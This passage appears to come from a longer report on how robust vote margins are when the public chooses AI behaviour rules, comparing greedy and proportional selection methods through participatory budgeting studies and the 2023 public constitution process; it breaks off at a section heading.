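"Random error" can mean several things that need different tests. *Measuring social consensus* (2024), for example, treats sampling uncertainty, confused voters and faults in recording votes as separate problems. For a vote on behaviour rules, the most important distinction is between careless votes, an unrepresentative sample of people, and opinions that change after the vote.

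The resampling model fits carelessness best, because it alters individual marks without changing who votes. However, it assumes that mistakes are independent. A confusing statement can mislead many voters in the same direction, and then the errors don't cancel out. Polis can also introduce errors, because it automatically records participants as agreeing with the statements they submit. Gelauff used submitters' other votes to predict their real opinions, and the prediction was disagreement for 18.5% of the statements with enough data. In the 2023 illustration, one such vote in group B would add about 0.017 to a statement's score. A developer could estimate carelessness by showing participants a few statements twice, and use the rate of inconsistent answers to choose a realistic noise level.

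A test of whether a different sample of people would have chosen a different list should redraw whole voters rather than single marks. The bootstrap, a standard technique, draws 1,000 ballots at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and runs the selection method again. Some voters appear more than once and others not at all. Because each ballot stays intact, the simulation preserves the groups of like-minded voters that proportional methods and group-aware consensus depend on.

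This kind of simulation cannot correct for the absence of people who were never likely to take part. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports on ten teams that the company paid to test ways of consulting the public. Some teams found that participants recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more supportive of how AI models behave. Most teams also had serious difficulty recruiting people with poor internet access. A larger sample recruited in the same way would reduce the random error but not this bias, so the list could look very stable and still misrepresent the public.

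Opinions can also change after the vote. According to OpenAI, many of the ten teams found that public opinion changed frequently, "even day-to-day". The company's summary gives no figures, and some of the change may have been sampling error or careless answers. If the changes were real, the date of a vote could determine which borderline rules pass.

Discussion can change even more minds. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a December 2024 workshop on AI regulation run with vTaiwan, a Taiwanese public consultation project. Participants discussed the five statements that had most divided an earlier online vote. The share who changed their stance ranged from 30.0%, on whether the market should deal with AI's effects on industry, to 53.1%, on whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data. Yet for two of the other statements, an index of consensus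 rose only from 0.44 to 0.47 and from 0.41 to 0.43. Many individual changes apparently cancelled out, as they do in the resampling model. Opinions may be firmer on the 2023 statements, because those were widely accepted rather than divisive.

Not all such changes cancel out. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*, on a public forum organised with Meta, reports that the attitudes of AI users and non-users became more alike after the discussions. Under group-aware consensus, such a shift can change whether a statement passes even if total support stays the same. If 95% of one group and 76% of an equally large one agree with a statement, it scores 0.722 and just misses the 2023 cut-off. If both groups move to 85.5%, it scores 0.731 and passes.

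Ballots from a single date contain no information about changes like these, so finding out how long a result will last requires another vote rather than added noise. Participants in one of the OpenAI-funded projects seemed to expect this. On average, 85% of them supported a clause saying that the chosen policy should be updated regularly as new issues arise and AI becomes more capable. A different list from a repeat vote would not necessarily mean the first list was wrong, since the first could have accurately recorded what people thought at the time.

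## Third view: how far the result depends on what was on the ballot

Flipping approvals and adding noise change how people vote but not the items on the ballot, which someone also has to choose. Rey, Endriss and de Haan (2020), in *Shortlisting Rules and Incentives in an End-to-End Model for Participatory Budgeting*, describe five residents who all rank the same project first, although only one of them thinks of proposing it. If that person stays at home, the project never reaches the ballot, and nobody can tell from the approval counts that it is missing.

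### Flipping a result without changing a vote

In *Participatory Budgeting Project Strength via Candidate Control*, Faliszewski and colleagues give an example with three projects and a budget of 2. The first project has three approvals and costs 1, the second has two approvals and costs 2, and the third has one approval and costs 1. GreedyAV accepts the first, skips the second because only 1 unit is left, and accepts the third.

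If officials remove the first project, GreedyAV still has the whole budget when it considers the second, so it now funds that project and has nothing left. The third project loses its place even though it has one fewer competitor.

The same example in reverse shows that adding an item can change which of the others is chosen. With only the second and third projects on the ballot, the second wins. Adding the first leaves too little money for the second, so the third is funded instead. Someone who wants an unpopular item chosen can therefore help it by proposing a popular one.

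Splitting an item can also change the list. In the ten-voter example, the six supporters of item a hold 6 units under Equal Shares, so they cannot buy it for 7. Suppose the organiser splits item a into seven behaviour rules with one idea each, and the same six voters approve all seven. Each piece costs 1, so the six voters buy six pieces and have no money left. The z voters still buy b. The list changes from b, c and d to b and six pieces of a, because the supporters of c and d have already spent everything. Under GreedyAV the split makes no real difference, since all seven pieces are selected and c follows them as before.

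### Measures based on removing rivals

Faliszewski and colleagues use removals to measure how close a losing item came to winning. The simplest measure is the smallest number of rivals that would have to be removed for the item to be chosen. Some rivals may have only just reached the ballot, perhaps because their proposers almost missed the deadline or because officials overlooked a formal fault. Proposers tend to prepare expensive projects carefully, so this is less likely for those projects. Another measure therefore uses the lowest total cost of a set of rivals whose removal would get the item chosen.

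Both measures assume that exactly the right rivals leave the ballot. A third measure is the item's chance of winning when a given number of randomly chosen rivals leave. The table gives all three measures for the losing items in the ten-voter example under GreedyAV.

| Losing item | Fewest removals | Cheapest set to remove | Chance after one random removal | Chance after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
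| b | 1 | a (cost 7) | 25% | 50% |
| d | 1 | c (cost 3) | 50% | 83% |
| e | 2 | c and d (cost 5) | 0% | 67% |

Item e needs more removals than b to win, but it has a better chance than b if two items are removed at random. Item b can win only if a is removed, while e is small enough to fit in the space left by several different pairs.

For each chosen item, we can check which removals of other items from the ballot would make it lose. In this example, no such removal would make a or c lose, although c would lose if it received two fewer approvals. An item can therefore be secure against changes to the ballot but still vulnerable to changes in the votes.

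Faliszewski and colleagues also adapt the Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power, to measure which rival matters most to a losing item. They define the rivalry between a losing item and a named rival as the losing item's chance of winning after the rival and a fixed number of random other items are removed. With one random removal, item e's chance is 100% if the named rival is a, 67% if it is c or d, and 33% if it is b. Item d isn't on the list, but it is as strong a rival as c because it would take the space if only c were removed.

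All these measures assume that voters would mark the remaining items as before. That assumption is less safe where a city caps the number of marks, because a voter whose favourite is removed can mark another item instead. In a process like the one in 2023, removing a statement would also remove its votes from the data that Polis uses to form opinion groups, which could change every other statement's score.

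### Removals in 543 real elections

Faliszewski and colleagues applied the measures to 543 approval-based elections from Pabulib. The largest had 160 projects and 90,494 voters. Under GreedyAV, more than 47% of the 10,531 losing projects could win after at most three well-chosen removals, and about a quarter needed only one. For the other three methods, between 37% and 43% could win after at most three.

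That may make the results look more fragile than they are, because removing one expensive winner frees money for many different losers. The cost of the removed projects helps to separate these cases. In Warsaw's citywide vote of 2023, one project could win only if expensive rivals were removed, while another needed only fairly cheap ones removed. The selection method could also matter. For a third project to win, the rivals that had to be removed were cheaper under GreedyCost than under GreedyAV.

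Random removals gave a clearer ranking in the 2019 vote in Ursynów, a Warsaw district. Some losing projects had almost no chance of winning even with three rivals removed, the most tested, while others were clearly closer. Under GreedyAV, one project's chances depended almost entirely on whether a particular rival was removed, and it hardly ever won when that rival stayed on the ballot. Under Phragmén, one losing project faced a stronger rival in another losing project than in most of the winners.

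The removal measures agree only modestly with the earlier ones. An item's chance of winning after one or two random removals correlated at 0.43 to 0.53 with its cost-reduction score, depending on the selection method. Allowing a third removal raised the top of the range to 0.56. The correlations with the number of new voters needed were lower, from 0.29 to 0.45.

Low correlations suggest that removals provide information the other measures don't, but tied scores also help explain them. Many losing projects have no chance of winning after so few removals, so they all score zero, however much they differ in approvals or cost. The measure is therefore better at identifying the strongest losers than at ranking the rest.

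### Which cases are quick to compute

Finding the fewest removals is easy or hard depending on the selection method and the costs. The same table applies to adding items, and to making a winning item lose instead of making a losing item win.

| Selection method | Equal costs | Small whole-number costs | Very large, varied costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GreedyAV and GreedyCost | Quick | Quick | NP-hard |
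| Phragmén and Equal Shares | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The middle column matters most for behaviour rules measured in ideas. For GreedyAV with such costs, nobody has published a fast way to find the fewest flips, but there is a fast way to find the fewest removals. Removing an item never changes the order of the others, so a program can go through the items ahead of the losing one and record, for every possible amount of remaining budget, the fewest removals that would leave that amount. The answer is the smallest number recorded for any amount that covers the losing item's cost. With 275 statements and a limit of 95 ideas, the program would compute about 26,000 numbers in moments. However, it would need a fixed cost for each statement, and the 2023 process did not have fixed costs.

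Faliszewski and colleagues ran this program on their whole collection in under 51 minutes. To find the chances after random removals, they instead tried removing every set of up to three projects, which took 38,000 hours of processor time for Phragmén and 5,000 for Equal Shares. A developer with one vote to analyse could test a random sample of removals, much as the noise model uses a sample of altered ballots.

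For greedy methods with large costs, Schierreich and Sornat (2026) give newer algorithms in *Algorithms for Candidate Control in Sequential Participatory Budgeting Rules* and the longer July version, *Algorithms for Candidate Control in Greedy Participatory Budgeting Rules*. They show that the search is manageable when few removals are enough and the items have only a few distinct costs. Both conditions are plausible in practice, because most losing projects need no more than ten removals and many proposers ask for the maximum allowed in their category.

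A quick approximation is not a reliable substitute for the exact number of removals. Schierreich and Sornat construct elections in which the true number is, for example, either 10 or at least 1,000, and telling the two cases apart is NP-hard. Their construction needs costs about 19 digits long, so it does not rule out approximation for behaviour rules whose costs are counted in ideas. It is still unknown whether similar algorithms exist for Phragmén and Equal Shares.

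### Proposers who hold items back

People who propose items can use these effects deliberately. *Project Submission Games in Participatory Budgeting* (Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues, 2025) studies groups that each want as much of the budget as possible for their own projects. In its example, a parks group and a cycling group compete for €75,000 under GreedyAV.

| Project | Cost | Supporters | Everything submitted | Park 1 withheld | Park 1 and Bike 1 withheld |
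|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park 1 | €50,000 | 6,000 | Funded | – | – |
| Park 2 | €30,000 | 5,000 | Not funded | Funded | Funded |
| Bike 1 | €10,000 | 4,000 | Funded | Funded | – |
| Park 3 | €30,000 | 3,000 | Not funded | Funded | Funded |
| Bike 2 | €7,000 | 2,000 | Funded | Not funded | Funded |
| Bike 3 | €7,000 | 1,000 | Funded | Not funded | Funded |

The parks group raises its total from €50,000 to €60,000 by withholding its most popular project. The cycling group then raises its total from €10,000 to €14,000 by withholding its own most popular project. Neither group can improve on this, and residents never get to vote on either withheld project.

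Such cases are a minority in practice. The study took 187 real elections with at most ten projects and divided the projects at random among two to five imaginary groups. Under GreedyAV, submitting everything was stable in 133 of the 187 elections with two groups and in 130 of 140 with five.

Where it was not stable, the groups' strategies reduced the number of voters with at least one approved project on the list by an average of 16% to 18% under GreedyAV, and by 7% to 12% under Equal Shares. Under Phragmén, the average change was at most 4% in either direction. Even when a group saw only a 1% sample of the ballots, choosing strategically what to submit was almost always at least as good for it as submitting everything.

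A developer that runs a pilot vote has a sample of this kind, and it may also write some of the items and moderate the rest. Nothing suggests that anyone exploited this in 2023. Giving every behaviour rule the same cost would remove the incentive to hold items back under GreedyAV, because submitting everything is then always a best choice. Under Phragmén and Equal Shares, holding an item back can still benefit the submitter.

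### Moderation and near-duplicates in 2023

The moderators of the 2023 vote kept about 24% of the statements. A share this low is not unusual for public proposals. Rey and colleagues report that about 30% of projects reached the ballot in Lisbon from 2008 to 2012. Votes on the surviving statements can show how the result would change if some of them were removed, but not if a rejected statement were added back, because that depends on how people would have voted on it.

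*The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* gives three aims for methods that shorten a list of proposals: representing many proposers, covering varied ideas, and sparing voters a long ballot. These aims can conflict. One method groups similar projects and keeps the most central one in each group, but Rey and colleagues prove that this can leave some proposers with fewer items than they could have had without reducing anyone else's number. To use this method on written statements, someone would also have to define how similar two statements are, and a different definition could produce a different ballot.

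Leaving similar statements on the ballot also affects the result. Suppose ten voters fill a five-place list, each behaviour rule takes one place, and ties go to the rule higher in the table.

| Invented behaviour rule | Supporters | GreedyAV | Equal Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should be unbiased. | Voters 1–6 | Chosen | Chosen |
| The AI should not have bias. | Voters 1–6 | Chosen | Chosen |
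| The AI should be objective. | Voters 1–6 | Chosen | Chosen |
| The AI should give clear answers. | Voters 1–6 | Chosen | Not chosen |
| The AI should admit mistakes. | Voters 1–6 | Chosen | Not chosen |
| The AI should protect privacy. | Voters 7–10 | Not chosen | Chosen |
| The AI should suit disabled users. | Voters 7–10 | Not chosen | Chosen |

Without the second and third sentences, both methods would choose the other five. With them, GreedyAV fills three places with nearly the same idea, and voters 7 to 10 get nothing. Under Equal Shares, each voter starts with half a unit, so voters 1 to 6 can together buy only three sentences. They spend everything on the three versions of one idea, so they lose the sentences about clear answers and admitting mistakes, and the other four voters are not hurt.

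Under GreedyAV, the privacy sentence needs three more approvals to be chosen, and it would need just as many if the sentences above it were all different. The approval margin therefore doesn't show whether near-duplicates kept it out. Removing either of the near-duplicates gets it chosen, so a developer could look for strong rivals that repeat each other.

The 2023 process avoided most of this crowding because its limit applied to distinct ideas. Huang and colleagues merged similar statements mainly so that an idea would not get extra weight in training just because several people had submitted it. They turned ten statements on objectivity and bias into four, six on avoiding harm into three, and nine on the relationship between humans and AI into five. The boundaries between ideas were a matter of judgement. For example, one of the ten statements on objectivity also covered sending users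 to other sources, and it contributed to two of the four merged statements.

Merging statements after the vote produces sentences that nobody voted on, so they have no margin. If 86% of each opinion group agree with one statement and 86% with another, the share who agree with both could be from 72% to 86%. At 72% in both groups, the combined statement would score 0.52, below the cut-off of 0.723 that each original passed. Merging before the vote would let participants judge the final wording.

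## Does a wider margin make a better selection?

A developer can widen the margins on its list by changing the selection method. A method that ignores the ballots and always returns the same list has the widest margins, but nobody would want it, so a wide margin alone can't justify a method. The disagreement is about how much a wide margin should count when the method does use the ballots.

One argument for greedy methods is stability, since noise changed their lists less often than those of proportional methods in the 460 real votes described earlier. Another is that they are easier to explain, which Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023) concede in *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World* even though their own results favour Equal Shares.

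Supporters of proportional methods can answer that some of this stability comes from leaving people out. Suppose the city where 60% of voters approve only infrastructure projects and 40% approve only leisure projects has 1,000 voters, all projects cost the same, and there are enough infrastructure projects to use up the budget. Under GreedyAV, a leisure project would need about 200 more approvals to win. If the minority shrank to 100 people, it would need about 800. The margin therefore grows as the minority shrinks. With a split of 510 to 490, the margin falls to 20 and the result looks fragile, but this reflects an almost evenly divided public.

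### How many items one approval can replace

The robustness level of a selection method is the largest number of chosen items that a single small change to the ballots can replace. *Robustness Among Multiwinner Voting Rules* introduced the idea for ranked ballots. Faliszewski and colleagues (2026) worked out the levels for seven approval-ballot methods, assuming that all items cost the same and the list has a fixed number of places. The last column concerns the fewest added approvals that would change the list.

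| Method | How it fills the list | Items one added approval can replace | Finding the outcome margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval Voting (GreedyAV with equal costs) | Takes the items with the most approvals | 1 | Quick |
| Satisfaction Approval Voting | Splits one point per voter equally among the items they approve, and takes the highest totals | All | Quick |
| Chamberlin–Courant | Finds the list that gives the most voters at least one approved item | All | NP-hard |
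| Proportional Approval Voting | Counts a voter's first approved item as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on, and finds the list with the highest total | All | NP-hard |
| Greedy versions of the previous two | Add one item at a time, whichever raises the score most | All | NP-hard |
| Phragmén | Lets supporters buy items as they earn money | All | NP-hard |

Removing an approval gives the same levels. GreedyAV's level stays at 1 only when costs are equal, because a long behaviour rule that gains one approval can displace several short ones.

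Satisfaction Approval Voting provides the simplest example of a complete change. Two voters fill a list of three, and each approves three items that the other doesn't. Each voter has one point, split equally among the items they approve, so every item gets a third of a point. The tie-break favours the first voter's items. If the first voter also approves one of the second voter's items, the first voter's point splits four ways, their original three items drop to a quarter of a point each, and the second voter's items replace all three.

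The example for Phragmén has ten voters. Nine each approve the item at the start of their row and the item at the top of their column. The tenth approves nothing. The list has three places, each item costs 1 unit, and Q items win ties against P items.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **P1** | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
| **P2** | Voter 4 | Voter 5 | Voter 6 |
| **P3** | Voter 7 | Voter 8 | Voter 9 |

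Every item has three supporters, who can together afford it at time 1/3. The tie-break selects Q1, Q2 and Q3. If the tenth voter approves P1, its four supporters can buy it earlier, at time 1/4. Voters 1, 2 and 3 then start saving again from zero, and each of them supports a different Q item. At time 1/3, the supporters of each Q item together have three quarters of a unit, while those of P2 and P3 have a full unit. One added approval has therefore changed all three selected items, to P1, P2 and P3.

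Equal Shares, which is not among the seven methods, makes the same switch on these ballots, whether Phragmén or rising allowances complete the list. GreedyAV replaces only one item, giving the list P1, Q1 and Q2.

However, voters 6 and 9 approve nothing on that new GreedyAV list. Under Phragmén, each of the first nine voters has one approved item both before and after the change. Phragmén replaced its whole list but treated those voters more evenly than GreedyAV, which replaced a single item. A robustness level measures how many items change, which can be a poor guide to what voters gain or lose.

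Real votes can also have several very different proportional lists. Boehmer, Glessen and Peters (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Proportionality in Approval-Based Multiwinner Elections*, found that proportionality conditions rule out few lists in many votes but most lists in some. Even when most lists were ruled out, the rest tended to differ widely. A proportional method that switches between two such lists may be choosing between equally fair results.

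The outcome margin can be easy to find even when the robustness level is high. Under Satisfaction Approval Voting, one approval can replace the whole list, yet the margin is quick to calculate. When costs are equal, Approval Voting also lets a developer calculate the exact chance that a given number of random added approvals would change the list, so the developer would not need repeated trials for this simple kind of noise.

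### Real votes are less extreme, and the evidence conflicts

In practice, the list of funded projects rarely changes completely. In the 460 votes, noise left almost all funded projects in place on average. As Boehmer and colleagues expected, the proportional methods were less stable.

Fairstein and colleagues found the opposite ranking. They recruited just over 1,800 people online to vote in four invented city elections, each with 10 or 20 projects, using six kinds of ballot. For each combination of election and ballot, about 58 people passed a check for careless voting. The researchers drew 40 of them at random, ran GreedyAV and Equal Shares, and repeated this 200 times. Under Equal Shares, almost every project either always won or never did. GreedyAV's results varied much more, except when voters had to choose a set of projects that fitted the budget.

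Boehmer and colleagues changed marks on the ballots, whereas Fairstein and colleagues removed voters entirely. Fairstein and colleagues also completed the Equal Shares list by assuming that voters benefit slightly from every project, which was the most stable completion step in the 460 votes.

The projects' costs probably mattered too. Fairstein and colleagues used the version of Equal Shares that treats all approved projects as equally valuable, which gave cheap projects a large advantage. In one of their elections, costs ranged from 24,000 to 320,000. Differences that large can outweigh differences in support, so that the same cheap projects win regardless of who votes. The researchers noticed that expensive projects rarely won and suspected that treating projects as equally valuable was the reason. GreedyAV ignores costs when ordering projects, so GreedyCost would have been a fairer comparison.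 If every behaviour rule took up one place, Equal Shares would lose this source of stability.

### What proportionality costs in total approval

Another objection to proportional methods is that they leave out some popular items. Baychkov and colleagues report that when a list has k places of equal cost, no proportional method can guarantee more than about 2/√k of the highest possible total number of approvals. For 100 places, that is about 20%.

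A vote with 1,000 people shows how the total can fall so far. Suppose 100 of them approve the same 100 items, and the other 900 form 90 groups of ten, with each group approving a different single item. GreedyAV fills the 100 places with the shared items, which have 10,000 approvals in total. A proportional method must select each group's item, because ten of the 1,000 people are entitled to one of the 100 places. That leaves ten places for shared items, so the total is 900 approvals for the groups' items plus 1,000 for the shared ones. These 1,900 approvals are 19% of GreedyAV's total, but GreedyAV's approvals all come from the same 100 people, and it selects nothing that the other 900 approve.

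Accepting lower total welfare doesn't always reduce the number of voters left with nothing they approved. Baychkov and colleagues give an example with ten voters, a budget of 100 and unequal costs, measuring welfare by the money spent on projects each voter approves. GreedyAV reaches 98% of the maximum, while Equal Shares, completed by a greedy method, reaches 57%. The most popular project costs 65, and its six supporters hold only 60 between them, so Equal Shares can't buy it. Yet each method leaves two voters with nothing they approved.

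Real votes are again less extreme. *Bridging in Participatory Budgeting* (Neoh, Chooi and colleagues, 2026) examined 338 votes with at most 13 projects and checked every affordable list of projects. Equal Shares reached the highest possible number of approvals in 77% of the votes, compared with 64% for GreedyAV. GreedyAV can miss the maximum by funding one popular project with money that would have paid for several smaller ones with more approvals in total. This fits *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises?* (2024), which found across 811 votes that Equal Shares tended to select more projects but less popular ones. In Aarau it chose 17, ten more than GreedyAV would have.

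For behaviour rules that each use one place, GreedyAV always achieves the highest total, so Equal Shares can at best match it.

### Letting two methods share the list

In *Mixed Voting Rules for Participatory Budgeting*, Baychkov, Brill and Utke (2026) propose splitting the budget between two methods. GreedyAV allocates an agreed share first, then Equal Shares allocates the rest, with larger allowances for voters who have benefited less so far.

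In the earlier example with five places, six voters approve five behaviour rules and four voters approve two others. If GreedyAV fills three places, the six voters have in effect paid half a unit each, and the other four use the remaining 2 units to buy both of their rules. The majority then gets three places and the minority gets two, as under Equal Shares alone. If GreedyAV fills four places, only 1 unit is left, and the four voters get one rule.

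The researchers tested such mixtures on 313 real votes with at least 20 projects. Giving GreedyAV 60% to 90% of the budget produced the best compromises between total approval and proportionality. Failures of a condition close to Extended Justified Representation became much more common only when GreedyAV's share reached 80%. GreedyAV alone already met that condition in most of the votes, so the two aims conflict less often than expected from the theory.

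Their main experiments did not measure how noise affects mixed lists, but mixing limits the worst case when all costs are equal. If GreedyAV fills six of ten places, one added approval can replace at most five choices, one of those six and the four chosen afterwards. *Robustness Among Multiwinner Voting Rules* describes a similar hybrid for ranked ballots, with a robustness level of about half the list.

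### Rewarding support across groups

Neoh and colleagues study a different aim, choosing items that connect voters. One of their scores counts the pairs of voters who both approve the same chosen item, for at least one item. In 222 of the 338 votes (66%), at least one list had both the most such pairs and the most approvals. GreedyAV's list had the most pairs in 71% of the votes, and Equal Shares' list in 56%.

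GreedyAV does well here because the score counts pairs of voters whether or not the two usually disagree. Suppose a public of 100 divides into groups of 60 and 40. An item that everyone in the larger group and no one in the smaller group approves creates 1,770 pairs. An item with 25 supporters in each group creates 1,225. Group-aware consensus reverses the order, because the first item scores 1 × 0 = 0 and the second scores 25/60 × 25/40, or about 0.26.

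Multiplying agreement across groups, as in the 2023 public constitution, therefore protects a minority from items it rejects, however large the majority. It also gives each vote in the smaller group more weight. In the earlier 2023 illustration, one vote in the smaller group changed the score about 1.8 times as much as one in the larger group. This ratio rises when agreement is lower in the smaller group, reaching about 2.3 at 95% agreement in the larger group and 76% in the smaller. If the groups made up 90% and 10% of participants and agreed equally, the ratio would be nine.

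Whether this is unfair depends on what the vote is for. Unequal weights are hard to defend if the aim is to count individuals equally, but they make sense if the aim is to find out whether each group accepts an item. They also make the estimate less precise. In the same illustration, the standard error at the cut-off was about 0.054. With a 90–10 split, only about 14 of the 139 votes on a statement would come from the smaller group, and the standard error would rise to about 0.085. The smaller the group a developer wants to protect this way, the more votes the developer needs from that group.

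Group-aware consensus also protects only the groups that the clustering detects, and it lets them block items but doesn't give them a share of the list. In the city divided between infrastructure and leisure, every project has no support in one of the groups, so every score is 0 and the method could not rank the projects.

### Evidence that could settle the choice

A developer can test much of the argument on its own ballots, because GreedyAV and Equal Shares are both quick to run. It could first check whether GreedyAV's list gives each sufficiently large, like-minded group its share. Some strict versions of this condition are quick to check. If the list passes, supporters of proportional methods have little to object to, and the developer can keep GreedyAV, the simpler method. If it fails, a specific group can claim that it did not get its share, and a wide margin does not address that claim.

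The length of the list can affect the result of this test. In a 2022 vote in the Warsaw district of Praga-Północ, Boehmer, Glessen and Peters found that the share of possible lists meeting a proportionality condition rose and fell unpredictably as the length changed. A developer should therefore repeat the test with lists a few places longer and shorter.

Supporters of greedy methods would want to know whether the proportional list depends on chance. The developer can test this by redrawing whole voters, as in the bootstrap, but should record which voters approved nothing on each simulated list as well as which items change. The instability does little harm if the items change while every group keeps its share, as with the P and Q items. But the method isn't protecting a minority reliably if that minority has three behaviour rules in one sample and none in the next.

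Neither test measures whether participants regard the result as fair. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023) describes a study design that a developer could copy. Participants saw the results of GreedyAV and Equal Shares, labelled only "Method A" and "Method B", and were asked how satisfied they were with each and how fair it seemed.

### Treating near-ties as ties

Whichever method it uses, a developer can avoid relying on a few approvals by treating very close results as ties. For example, it could call a behaviour rule tied if the rule makes the list in between 25% and 75% of simulated samples. The developer needs to fix this range before the vote. Otherwise, it could declare ties only where it dislikes the result. Some rules will still fall near the edges of the range, but for these, a few approvals can affect only whether the rule gets further consideration.

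The earlier suggestion to adopt all the tied items works best when there are few of them. In the 2023 illustration, scores within one standard error of the cut-off run from about 0.67 to 0.78. The median statement scored 0.70, so that range may well have contained dozens of the 275 statements, and adopting them all could have made the list much longer.

A second vote on the tied items gives a more precise answer if there is a real difference between them. *Robustness Among Multiwinner Voting Rules* similarly suggests that a research funder could invite more experts when a few changed rankings would alter its decision. But precision improves slowly as more people vote. If 1,000 people choose between two behaviour rules, random error alone can produce a lead of six percentage points. To reliably detect a true lead of one point, the developer would need roughly 40,000 voters or more, so it should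 decide in advance what to do if the second vote is also close.

One option is a lottery. Kehne, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Sornat (2025) argue in *Robust Committee Voting, or The Other Side of Representation* that items with similar supporters should have similar chances of selection, which no method without randomness can ensure. They designed lotteries that select only proportional lists and limit how much one voter can change any item's chance.

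That effect can't be made arbitrarily small. With 1,000 voters and ten places, 100 people who all approve only the same item are entitled to have it chosen. If none of them approved it, it would not have to be chosen. Its chance may therefore have to rise from 0 to 1 over 100 changed ballots, an average of one percentage point each. The guarantee for the researchers' main method is much weaker. Its limit on the effect of one ballot grows with the cube of the number of places, divided by the number of voters. That ratio is 1 here, so the guarantee sets no useful limit for a vote of this size. With a million voters, the ratio is 0.001.

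A deliberative panel, a small group that discusses the question before deciding, suits cases where the wording or the reasons are in doubt. It could find that two tied sentences express the same concern, or that one lost support because people misread it. The panel could then propose a clearer sentence for the second vote, leaving the final choice to the wider public. A panel of 100 would be a poor way to measure which of two rules is slightly more popular, because random error in the lead would typically be about ten percentage points.

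## Where voting on AI values differs from voting on public projects

Researchers designed vote margins for projects that a city funds one by one and then builds. A model has to weigh each behaviour rule against other rules, and may not follow a rule even after the developer adopts it. Margins can still be useful for behaviour rules, but several of these differences change what a margin measures.

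### Rules that conflict

A playground and a library rarely interfere with each other, but two behaviour rules can apply to the same request and call for different responses. In the 2023 process, the researchers' starting statements included one that the AI should protect free speech even when content is offensive and another that it should not say racist or sexist things. The two conflict when a user asks for a racist joke. Huang and colleagues selected each statement independently and left such trade-offs to the model. They acknowledge that settling these trade-offs will need much more human input.

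A vote can produce a conflict even if every voter's own views are consistent. Suppose 30 people vote on three invented behaviour rules.

| Invented behaviour rule | 12 voters | 10 voters | 8 voters | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should answer every question. | Yes | No | Yes | 20 |
| The AI should give only complete answers. | Yes | Yes | No | 22 |
| The AI should never give dangerous details. | No | Yes | Yes | 18 |

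The 12 voters want complete answers even to dangerous questions, the 10 want the AI to refuse such questions, and the 8 want it to answer them with the dangerous details removed. Each position makes sense, but no model can follow all three rules when a question is dangerous. If the list has three places and the next most popular rule has 6 approvals, GreedyAV chooses all three despite this contradiction. The margins are also wide, since even the rule on dangerous details could lose 11 approvals and stay on the list.

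Judgement aggregation is the study of how to combine people's yes-or-no judgements into a consistent set. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) suggest that choosing principles for a model is closer to this than to combining preferences. The central requirements then include consistency and completeness, which means that the result settles every question at issue. An and Du leave open whose principles should count, which conflicts to resolve and how to break ties.

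A simple procedure of this kind picks the conflict-free list with the most total approvals. In the example, it would leave out the rule on dangerous details, but that rule's margin is much smaller. If two of the 12 voters switched their approval to it from the rule on answering every question, the totals would become 20 and 18, and the AI would refuse dangerous questions instead of answering them in full. For conflicting rules, the useful margin is therefore the gap between them, not the distance to the last place on the list.

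A high cut-off prevents some conflicts. A voter with consistent views approves at most two of the three rules, so the three approval rates cannot all exceed two thirds. The 2023 cut-off required estimated agreement of at least 72.3% in each opinion group, so it would have blocked this conflict. It would not have blocked seven rules that conflict only when all seven apply, because each could have the support of six sevenths (about 86%) of both groups. Multiplying the two groups' rates gives a score of 0.735, just above the cut-off of 0.723. A cut-off also doesn't stop people from agreeing with statements that conflict, since each can sound reasonable alone.

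City projects can conflict too, for instance if residents choose a car park and a garden for the same plot, but officials can find that conflict on a map before the vote. A conflict between two sentences about AI behaviour may appear only when a user asks a particular question. Courts face the same difficulty. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes how a legal rule's meaning becomes clearer as judges apply it to varied cases, and how judges balance competing interests when existing rules do not decide a case. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that someone must still use discretion when a constitution's principles conflict.

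A developer could give some of that discretion back to the public by asking participants to vote on specific cases, as Huang and colleagues suggest for future work. A vote between two responses to one case has an ordinary two-way margin.

### Judging single rules and whole lists

Behaviour rules can also complement one another, so the most popular individual rules may not form the most popular list. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) compared two constitutions of ten principles each. An existing method inferred one from people's choices between pairs of AI responses. The other came from the researchers' new method, which also used people's written reasons for such choices and their general statements about how AI should behave.

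The researchers showed both constitutions in full to 51 people. Of these, 41 preferred the new constitution for themselves, and 40 preferred it for governing AI behaviour across the United States. Another 50 people each rated six individual principles, three from each constitution, without seeing the rest. This group showed no such preference, as their personal agreement on a five-point scale averaged 4.44 for principles from the new constitution and 4.57 for those from the older method, a difference within random error.

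The new principles also scored slightly lower than the constitution that most people rejected on all seven measures of quality, such as clarity and feasibility. The paper reports a statistically significant difference on only one of the seven, but its error ranges exclude zero on two, fairness and "faithfulness" (resistance to distortion).

Coverage probably explains part of this. Factual accuracy was the most common reason people gave for their choice of constitution, mentioned by 19 of 51, yet the factuality principle ranked tenth of 20 when people rated each principle separately. One participant pointed out that only the new constitution dealt with false information. A principle on accuracy is worth more if nothing else on the list covers the subject, and separate votes on each principle cannot show this.

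The study compared only one pair of constitutions, and the two groups did different tasks. Most average ratings were above 4 out of 5, which left little room for differences, while a direct comparison requires people to choose. Some of the contrast may therefore come from the questions rather than from how the principles work together.

The best reply to this objection is the framework from Bachmann and colleagues, which treats choosing a constitution as electing a set of winners. Separate votes can fill the set, and people can then vote on it as a whole. Bell and colleagues recommend a similar step because the people affected have never seen the constitution that their method generates. A final vote would have its own margin. In Bell and colleagues' study, 16 of the 41 people who personally preferred the new constitution would have had to switch to reverse the result.

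### Votes on only part of the ballot

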